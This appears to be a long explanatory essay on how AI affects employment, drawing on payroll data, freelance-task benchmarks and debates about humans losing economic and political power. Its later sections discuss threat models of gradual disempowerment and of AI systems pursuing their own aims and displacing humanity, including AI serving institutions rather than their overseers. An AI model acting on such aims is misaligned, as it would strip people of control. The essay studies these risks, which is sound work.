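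About 160 million people work in the United States. Roughly 3 million are nurses, 4 million are home health and personal care aides, 4 million are schoolteachers, and 1 million look after young children. Together they make up 12 million workers, or 7.5 percent of the total. Doctors, hairdressers, waiters, clergy and many others also deal with people all day, but the sector of jobs that exist because people want human company would have to grow several times over to employ everyone else.

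Paid work that gives people personal attention could grow a great deal if people wanted more of it. If each of the 340 million Americans bought five hours a week of another person's undivided attention, as care, lessons, massage or conversation, the work would take about 49 million people, nearly a third of the present workforce, with each working 35 hours a week and serving seven customers.

The harder question is who would pay them. People could pay one another, with the nurse hiring the music teacher and the music teacher hiring the masseur. But they would also need food, energy and housing, and if machines produce those, much of what they earn will go to the owners of machines and land. Suppose that they spend 40 percent of their income on one another's services and 60 percent on everything else. Then for every $100 that the owners spend on human services, the workers earn

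100 + 40 + 16 + … = about $167,

of which they pay $100 back to the owners. Their total income therefore depends on how much the owners of machines want to buy from them, or on how much governments tax the owners to pay for care and teaching. If the owners want only $10 worth of human company, the total falls to about $17, however much the workers would like to hire one another.

People may prefer a person and still not get one. Few shoppers asked for self-checkout tills, and hardly anyone enjoys automated telephone menus, but companies save money by using them. Some of the preference may also fade. A patient who wants a human nurse to hold her hand may be happier if a machine washes her. Live music, religious services and the care of small children seem much safer from automation, because the person is a large part of what people want.

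### Designing AI to work with people

The experiments on human-AI teams mostly paired people with machines designed to work alone. In an October 2026 essay, the Stanford economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan argue that building AI this way is a choice. They think the AI industry assumes the technology naturally leads to automation, and neglects the engineering that collaboration would require. They don't object to automation itself, and they say people sometimes oppose it out of narrow self-interest.

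They propose, among other things, that researchers work on three problems:

- AI agents should show their sources, assumptions and doubts as they go, so that a person can step in before the end. Unger and Narayanan call such systems white-box agents.
- Agents should respond fast enough for a real conversation. A colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question isn't much of a collaborator.
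- People should be able to steer an agent continually while it works, instead of giving it instructions and inspecting the result later.

One thought experiment concerns programming. Coding agents write code that people can read because they learned from enormous public collections of it. If those collections had never existed, companies might have trained agents to produce finished programs directly, and no programmer could have understood or corrected them. Such agents could only have replaced programmers. Law, medicine and most sciences have no comparable public record of how people do the work, only of the results.

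Design does seem to matter. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on creative work in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when AI commented on their writing. When AI wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to it. Kulveit and colleagues blame the industry's tests, which usually set a machine against a person and count the problem as solved when the machine wins. They want developers to also test how well people do with the machine. These tests cost much more because they need human participants, so they would keep them mainly for systems nearly ready for release.

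In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, published in The Atlantic, the economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google give a practical reason for deciding early which kind of tool to build. They argue that a machine built to do a whole task is a poor collaborator when it fails, because it leaves a person to catch rare disasters in work she didn't do. That job is dull and hard to do well.

### Will companies buy it?

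A better tool for teamwork will spread only if it is profitable, and it has to compete with a machine that needs no team. A company with one employee can serve as an example, with invented figures.

| | Value of output | Employee's pay | Cost of AI | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee alone | $120,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Employee with AI | $150,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| AI alone | $100,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

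The employee and the AI produce the most together, but the company earns more by letting her go. This doesn't harm the economy if she finds other work worth $80,000. If the best she can find is worth $30,000, the country loses $30,000 of output a year while the company gains $20,000. The company would keep her if she accepted less than $60,000, so even with good design, she may have to take a pay cut to keep her job.

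Markets do reward collaboration when AI alone isn't good enough. If its unsupervised work were worth only $70,000, the company would keep the employee at her full salary. Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after trying full automation and being disappointed, which fits what Chen and Stratton found about code review. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which classifies 52 percent of tasks on its systems as helping a person rather than replacing one, up from 47 percent in 2025. But some of those people may be guiding the AI only because it can't yet do the work without them.

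Companies may also underestimate what they lose. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that wages show up in the accounts immediately, while the harm from having nobody who understands the system appears years later. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now but has no experts in ten years. Rohde offers no new data, but the reasoning is sound if the company still needs experts then. If AI has replaced them too, the company loses little.

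White-box agents raise a further difficulty, because building one for lawyers requires a step-by-step record of how lawyers work, including their false starts and corrections. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to automate the work. Each time a lawyer corrects a collaborative agent, she may be giving developers the example they need to build a successor that works without her. Teaching developers how their designs affect jobs, as INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* recommends, will not remove the incentive to use the records this way, though rules about who owns them might.

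### Why variety is not enough

Suppose the world has 1,000 kinds of work, and AI is better and cheaper than people at 99 percent of them. People keep 10. If the world is ten times as complicated and has 10,000 kinds of work, people keep 100 and AI takes 9,900, so people's share is still 1 percent. Their place depends on whether the remaining kinds of work are in great demand, as care might be, or are curiosities.

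Complexity can also weaken people's comparative advantage. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, studied what happens when AI carries out several steps in a row. Suppose AI gathers the figures for a report, a person decides which odd ones to leave out, and AI writes the text. The person can do the middle step for $3, while AI's mistakes at that step cost $5 on average. But if it costs $2 to explain the figures to her and another $2 to pass her decisions back, using her costs $7, so the company will leave the step to AI despite its mistakes. The more steps a process has, the more such handovers it may need.

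A complicated world also changes constantly, and change favours whoever learns faster. When a country rewrites its tax law, every accountant has to study the new rules, while an AI company has to teach them to only one system and can then update every copy. The common argument that such changes mean the world will always need human adaptability holds only if people adapt faster than machines do.

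For now, the world's variety protects one advantage people have, which is local knowledge. A district nurse knows which patient lies about taking his pills, and a plumber knows what a house's previous owner did to the pipes. Nobody has written these things down, so machines can't learn them by reading. Such knowledge is a good reason to expect many jobs to survive after machines do well on tests. It will keep people employed for as long as gathering it by machine costs more than paying someone who already has it.

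## What has happened to human work so far?

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. The clearest sign of harm is that employers have become less willing to hire people in their early twenties for the kinds of work that AI does best.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll of companies that employ more than 26 million Americans. The study follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over. Software developers, for example, are highly exposed, while home health aides are not.

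Employment at these companies grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group it grew by 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the two most exposed groups at the start, there were 890 at the end. There would have been 1,100 if their employment had grown as fast as that of young workers in the other groups, so the shortfall was 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

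Companies hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. Existing workers mostly kept their jobs, and the harm fell on those who would have been hired next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the change was in the number of jobs rather than in basic pay, although Imas expects AI to affect wages first.

They then used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude, its AI system, to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to Claude. In occupations where people mostly used Claude to help them with a task, employment was flat or rising, especially for workers over 40. This may be because AI can more easily replace what a graduate has learned from textbooks than what an older colleague has learned on the job.

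The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish monthly figures. According to ADP Research, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 4.3 percent lower in June 2026 than a year before. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that it was 3 percent lower in July, the 34th month of decline in a row. The July drop is smaller, but it is measured from a level that was already low, so it doesn't show a recovery. Young people are doing better in some work that AI hardly touches. In the October update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), employment of home health aides was growing fastest among the youngest workers.

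### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and other economists have offered different explanations. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is another possible explanation. Beginners learn a lot from coworkers sitting nearby, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Many jobs exposed to AI are also ones that people can do from home.

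Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
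| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work explains a little of it. Education explains about half, and the last two estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could be zero.

The result for education is hard to interpret. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that has made life harder for recent graduates would look like an effect of AI. But if AI is taking over the work that graduates used to be hired for, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports AI as the cause. However, exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller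 in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large companies and exposed jobs.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in one of those surveys, the Current Population Survey, which the government uses to measure unemployment. They chose June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer, and because this may have been the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still said they wanted a job raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu also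 found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, so that explanation remains possible.

Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. She may still be much worse off, but the unemployment rate wouldn't show it. In ADP's records, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent.

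The pattern is different in Canada. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study of labour surveys up to August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4 percent before ChatGPT to 3.3 percent. In the jobs that AI seemed most likely to take over, it fell only from 3.2 to 3 percent. The rate for jobs that involve a lot of coding fell more, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent in 2020 and 2021, and companies may have hired too many people then.

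Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that American companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. This is a small share of all layoffs, since American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too low, because companies don't have to give a reason for cuts and it leaves out jobs that they never advertised because of AI. It could also be too high, because a chief executive who hired too many people would probably rather blame AI than admit the mistake.

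Hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI seems to have fallen, at least at the larger American companies that ADP serves. AI probably accounts for some of the fall, because the losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than to help with it, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. Nobody yet knows whether AI accounts for most of the fall.

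### How widely do companies use AI?

Small effects on employment are less surprising if most companies have hardly begun to use AI. Ordinary people took it up quickly, though. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), close to 53 percent of the population was using generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet.

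Businesses have been slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The survey counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37 percent.

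The last figure could mean that AI is less useful than its makers claim, or that companies are still learning to use it. Electric motors had similarly been on sale for decades before most factories changed their layouts to benefit from them.

AI itself creates some demand for human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients' AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. Both companies profit when people believe that AI creates work, but these projects are the kind of new work that kept people employed in the past.

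### Can AI finish a paid job?

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on whole jobs that a client once paid somebody to do. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include animation, architecture, music, data analysis and product design. The typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

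When the index began, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6 of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent, or about 38. Part of the increase came from giving the newer agents more software, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised their work until they improved it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best score today would probably be higher.

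One project required a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws.

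Such mistakes are easy to miss without opening the files in the right software. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, the agent passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, whereas people had passed it on 6.3 percent. Using AI to grade AI on this kind of work may therefore produce a score nearly three times too high.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of using AI. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged, and the client would still have to identify the acceptable ones. Actual spending was probably lower, and prices fall quickly. But for now, the cost of failed attempts is a reason to hire a freelancer even for some projects that AI can do.

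Scores are far higher on GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from 44 occupations that are important to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that, on a set of 220 tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as a professional's or better 83 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because a document that follows clear instructions is easier for AI to produce than an animated film with a soundtrack. The difference shows that claiming AI can do some percentage of human work means little without naming the work.

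An AI could score perfectly on both tests and still be unable to do parts of the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work and anything that requires talking to the client. A freelance architect, for example, might have to find out that a client who asked for a bigger kitchen really wants more light, and neither test measures that skill.

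AI might improve in sudden jumps, mastering one kind of work at a time, or gradually at nearly everything. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) used more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers to measure AI's performance on over 6,000 written tasks, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. That should give workers more warning than a sudden breakthrough would. But it also makes changing occupation less of an escape, because AI will be improving at the new work too.

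### Longer tasks, and research on AI itself

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It calls this the system's 50 percent time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has since corrected its method, lowering recent figures by up to a fifth.

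By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Finding the task length at which a system fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that the system usually fails, and METR has too few. Longer tasks are expensive to produce because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

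A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do two days of work in every job. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

Research on AI may be the work that matters most for the future, since systems that can do it could speed up everything else. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise this work. The figure deserves limited trust because Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings. A rise that large is unlikely to be entirely measurement error, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it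 is.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents were given the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A second AI system did no better on one of the questions. Two papers is a very small sample, and people may be hard to please about a question they have spent months on. Still, the result fits what happened in software, where the amount of code increased far more than the amount of finished software. In both cases, AI did the part that used to take most of the time, and the work that remained was judgement.

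### Three forecasts

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the best-known forecasts into three groups.

| Group | When AI can do many work tasks reliably | New jobs for people | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Too few | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman |
| The patient | In more than 10 years | A moderate number, often supervising AI | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
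| The excited | They disagree | Very many | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |

The alarmed camp disagrees with the patient camp mainly about machines. The patient camp thinks that AI's unreliability, and the difficulty of changing how a company works, will slow everything down. The alarmed and excited camps disagree about the economy. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to watch them. The remaining employee gets more done, but a shorter queue doesn't make people eat more, so three jobs disappear. The excited camp replies that shoppers will spend the savings on something else.

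Some of the people in the table disagree less than it suggests. Korinek thinks labour may become "optional for the economy" if companies succeed in building AGI. Autor is optimistic, but he regards a large increase in good jobs as possible, not as what will happen by default. Their predictions depend on different conditions, so one could agree with both. The venture capitalists Andreessen and Tan expect the new jobs to come anyway.

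The best-known claim by Martha Gimbel, an economist at Yale's Budget Lab, is about the present, so she doesn't belong in any of the groups. She and her colleagues found in 2025 that AI had not noticeably disrupted the American labour market as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that work and agree with it, and it is also consistent with the future Korinek describes.

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check. Tawil quotes him as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. So far, employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen by 11 percent in three and a half years, and AI may not have caused all of that. The decline would have to speed up a lot for him to be right. Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, published in September 2026, are harder to check. They describe what the company thinks could happen, but it gave no probabilities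 and so didn't commit to expecting any of them.

### What would tell the two views apart?

Good employment figures in 2026 can't prove that people will always have work, just as the large number of horses in America in 1910 didn't mean that horses would always be needed. But the sceptics predicted that there would be no mass unemployment, and they deserve credit for being right.

How much credit a sceptic deserves depends on what the other side predicted. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without mass unemployment at 95 percent, and someone who expects AI to displace people in the 2030s had put it at 90 percent. The absence of mass unemployment would then favour the sceptic by 95 to 90, which should hardly change anybody's mind. If someone who expected mass unemployment by now had put the chance at 20 percent, the same evidence would favour the sceptic over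 that person by nearly five to one.

National totals are also a poor way to detect the start of a change. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in ADP's sample, and a little over half of them were in jobs more exposed to AI. Even if AI had caused the entire 19 percent gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1 percent of the total, a loss that an ordinary change in interest rates could hide.

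Other observations would be more informative.

| What to watch | If people keep finding new work | If people are becoming economically obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Young people who can't get exposed jobs | They reach similar pay elsewhere within a few years | They stay in worse jobs, and the gap spreads to workers in their thirties |
| New kinds of work | Employers hire people for them | AI does most of them from the start |
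| Pay for work that AI can do | It holds up as AI gets cheaper | It falls along with the price of AI |
| Companies that use AI most | They grow and take on more people | They grow without taking on more people |
| The recovery after the next recession | Hiring for exposed jobs returns | Output returns, but the hiring doesn't |

No single row would be decisive. A company can grow without hiring while its customers spend the money they save at another company that does hire, so the fourth row means little unless total employment also falls. Pay responds slowly because employers dislike cutting it. The gap among young workers could spread to people in their thirties simply because the same people grow older.

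New work would be the best guide, but the American census index of job titles counts only work that people do. Someone would have to record new tasks as companies invent them and note whether each went to a person or a machine. Until then, the next recession may be more revealing. Companies often put off reorganising while business is good, and a manager who has to cut staff in a bad year will find out whether she needs to hire them back.

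## Would people keep their share and their say if they were not needed?

Even if AI eventually takes most paid work, people need not become poor. In the last row of the example based on Restrepo's model, 100 workers together earned $5 million a year, while the owners of compute received $495 million. A 1 percent tax on the owners' income, paid out to the workers, would nearly double the workers' income. A 10 percent tax would give each worker almost $500,000 a year on top of her wages.

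There would be plenty to share, but somebody would have to share it with people whose work hardly mattered. Rich countries already do this for pensioners. But pensioners can vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had to support nearly all its people without needing work from any of them.

### Why institutions serve people now

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its societies without any AI system rebelling. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because economies, governments and cultures have always needed human workers, officials and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think that this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because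 they have never been without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore mostly make what ordinary people want and can buy with their wages. If AI did the work, most of those wages would stop, and companies would produce for whoever had the money.

Competition may push companies to rely more on AI whether or not their managers like it. A company whose managers check every decision could lose customers to one that lets AI decide at once. Governments tax wages and regulate working conditions but have few similar rules for AI. And once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

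People could lose influence while growing richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Everyone might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while most of the economy served purposes that no human had chosen. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer get what they need to live, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Governments have given people schools and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. Soldiers and police officers also come from the population, and they can refuse to fire on it. The British government had to send 12,000 men against the Luddites and trust them to obey. A government with an army of machines would not have that worry, and AI could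 help it find the organisers of a protest before anyone marched.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is more speculative. They compare ideas to living things that spread from person to person. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, though it may do terrible harm first. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers.

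Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later AI systems. Some systems from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

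Being needed has never been enough to protect people. Slave owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have power over those who need them only if they can refuse to cooperate. People can also gain rights for other reasons. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, although the planters still wanted the labour, partly because a mass campaign had persuaded the public that slavery was wrong. So moral conviction may still protect people after their labour loses its value, but they would depend on it much more.

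### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues think that if a government stepped in after the economy stopped providing for people, it could move the problem instead of solving it.

1. AI companies replace workers, so wages fall and the government collects less income tax.
2. The government taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income.
3. The government now depends on the companies for its revenue, and citizens depend on the government for their food.
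4. Citizens who dislike a policy can no longer strike or withhold taxes, but the government can withhold their income.

The payments would make people less poor but more dependent. A worker who loses her savings to a corrupt official can still earn a living next month, while someone who lives entirely on a state payment can't.

Influence could spread from business to politics in the same way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies would have far more money, and their products would be a far better means of persuasion.

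The weak point in this account is that people would probably notice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only processes that reinforce one another, with no serious resistance. He points out that beliefs about the future change it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, if enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise while they still have power and prove the prediction false. He thinks this could cause a sudden social upheaval before the most advanced AI arrives.

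Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out politics is incomplete. The open letters of 2023 and 2025 are already a form of resistance. But resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites. It also depends on timing, because a general strike would be a serious threat today but no threat in an economy that ran without workers.

### Lessons from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AGI to put the powerful in a similar position. Today a government that builds schools gets richer taxpayers, and a company that offers paid family leave attracts better employees. If machines produced nearly all the wealth, neither would gain much from these investments. As an example of what can follow, they cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than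 $24 trillion in the ground, though most of its people are very poor.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then lay people off from the bottom up. Large American companies have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. Drago and Laine also fear that whoever is rich when AGI arrives will stay rich, because talented outsiders will no longer be able to work their way up.

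The comparison rests on the "resource curse", a term that Richard Auty coined in 1993 for the tendency of countries rich in minerals to do worse than others. Krugman calls it a familiar but controversial idea. One dispute is over whether oil drives out manufacturing, and Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, says the experience of Norway, Chile and Australia does not support the claim that it does. Drago and Laine worry instead that rulers with another source of income will neglect their people.

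Norway is a problem for this argument too. It found a huge oil field in 1969 and remained one of the best governed and most equal countries in the world. The state takes most of the profits from oil and puts them into a fund that invests abroad, and the government normally spends only about what the fund is expected to earn. Norway had been a democracy with honest officials and strong unions for decades before it found the oil, so voters could decide what to do with the money.

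This suggests that democratic countries would have a good chance of sharing the income from AI if they made the rules before most of it arrived. It is less encouraging for people in countries that aren't democracies now. It also doesn't show that democracy could survive full automation, because Norway's government has always needed its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes, and the country's army, courts and hospitals would stop without them.

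### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

One critic accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its author describes as very rough, argues that in the convincing versions of the story, either a few people end up with nearly all the power or AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims people did not intend. The critic guesses that an outcome in which AI does as it is told and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either of these.

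The economic part of this criticism is strong. If people stop earning wages, the income from machines goes to the machines' owners, who are human. The owners don't have to understand the economy, because AI can invest for them. Even if some AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent. The critic also asks how the dozens of people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control by accident. These leaders would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another.

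Kulveit replied that ownership can become a formality. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose forerunners collected customs duties for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say over the money, but the present king has almost none. Kulveit expects that an AI system working for a government department would serve the department rather than the minister who nominally runs it. Another reader objected that the history of the English monarchy is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss of influence, since Charles I was executed and Parliament drove out James II.

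Another of the paper's authors thought leaders might see the danger and accept it anyway. A president or chief executive might be content to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders accepted this, their more cautious rivals would have to do the same or fall behind.

They also disagree about culture. The critic thinks that as long as people have the money, they will decide which films, news and companions succeed, and that others will see that people harmed by AI are doing badly and will avoid copying them. Kulveit answers that culture also shapes what people want to buy. A third participant suggested a limit to this influence. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because few writers on the king's side were as witty, but AI could supply wit to every side. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 percent of the content, that 1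 percent might be as entertaining as the rest.

The critic has the stronger case against the claim that every human would lose power while AI remained obedient, because nobody has described in detail how the people at the top would lose theirs. But most people are not at the top, and a retired bus driver whose government no longer needs her has lost her influence whether it has passed to a machine or to thirty billionaires. For most people, that loss would be political obsolescence, and the critic agrees that it could happen even if nobody set out to seize power.

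### Ownership, payments and safeguards

The proposed remedies would give people property, income or a direct say.

| Remedy | What people would have | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| A basic income for everyone | A regular payment without having to work | A government cuts it |
| Shares in AI companies | Dividends and perhaps votes | They sell the shares, or the state takes them |
| A public fund that owns part of the industry | A common income, as in Norway | Politicians spend the capital |
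| Human approval of important decisions | A power to say no | Approval becomes a rubber stamp |
| Personal AI delegates | Expert help in dealing with companies and the state | The delegate serves its maker instead |

Past programs that gave citizens payments or shares have had mixed results. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Although the dividend is very popular, the governor cut it by about half in 2016, when the price of oil was low, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold them cheaply because they needed the money, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A fund that nobody can sell would prevent such sales, but a government could still cut the payments, as Alaska's did.

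O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want to go further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They think that any AI system developed in an economy that aims at endless growth will end up serving growth. They would treat AI as a commons, tax wealth to pay for a basic income, and limit the total resources the economy may use. The limit addresses a problem that payments alone do not, since an income is worth little if someone richer is buying all the farmland. But a country that adopted such limits alone might fall behind its rivals, and it would have to keep them in force against companies that would gain a great deal from removing them.

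Kulveit and colleagues regard restrictions on AI as stopgaps for the same reason. They support taxes on AI revenue and laws that keep humans in charge of critical decisions, but they expect the pressure to evade these measures to grow with the profits at stake. They also want researchers to track people's loss of influence, for instance by recording what fraction of large companies' major decisions AI makes. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

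The critic would wait, since people will understand a gradual problem better once it has started and will have better AI to help them. Waiting is sensible for the details but risky for the basic rules on ownership and voting, because people can bargain for those much more effectively while employers and governments still need them.

### Gorillas, ants and the Sun

All of this assumes that AI systems do what somebody tells them. If they had aims of their own and became more capable than people, taxes and elections might not restrain them.

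Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. Humans and gorillas share an ancestor, but humans became more intelligent. People cleared the forests for farms and timber, not because they hated gorillas. Gorillas now survive only where people let them, even though gorillas are stronger.

The comparison with gorillas shows how a species can lose control of its future without anyone intending it harm, but not that AI will have aims that conflict with ours. People are designing AI systems and can test them before releasing them, a chance gorillas never had with the first humans.

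Some people hope that AI systems would trade with humans instead of pushing them aside. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing we want and we would take it if they did. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, calls this reply broadly wrong, and there is a good case for her view. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes or hunting pests in a greenhouse, and plenty of people would give them sugar in return. But nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree on terms with it. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face that obstacle.

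Being able to negotiate doesn't help someone with nothing to offer, though, and it doesn't stop the stronger side from taking what it wants. Ants are also a poor guide to what would happen if AI wanted the land under a city. Builders don't negotiate with the ants on a building site, and probably wouldn't even if they could.

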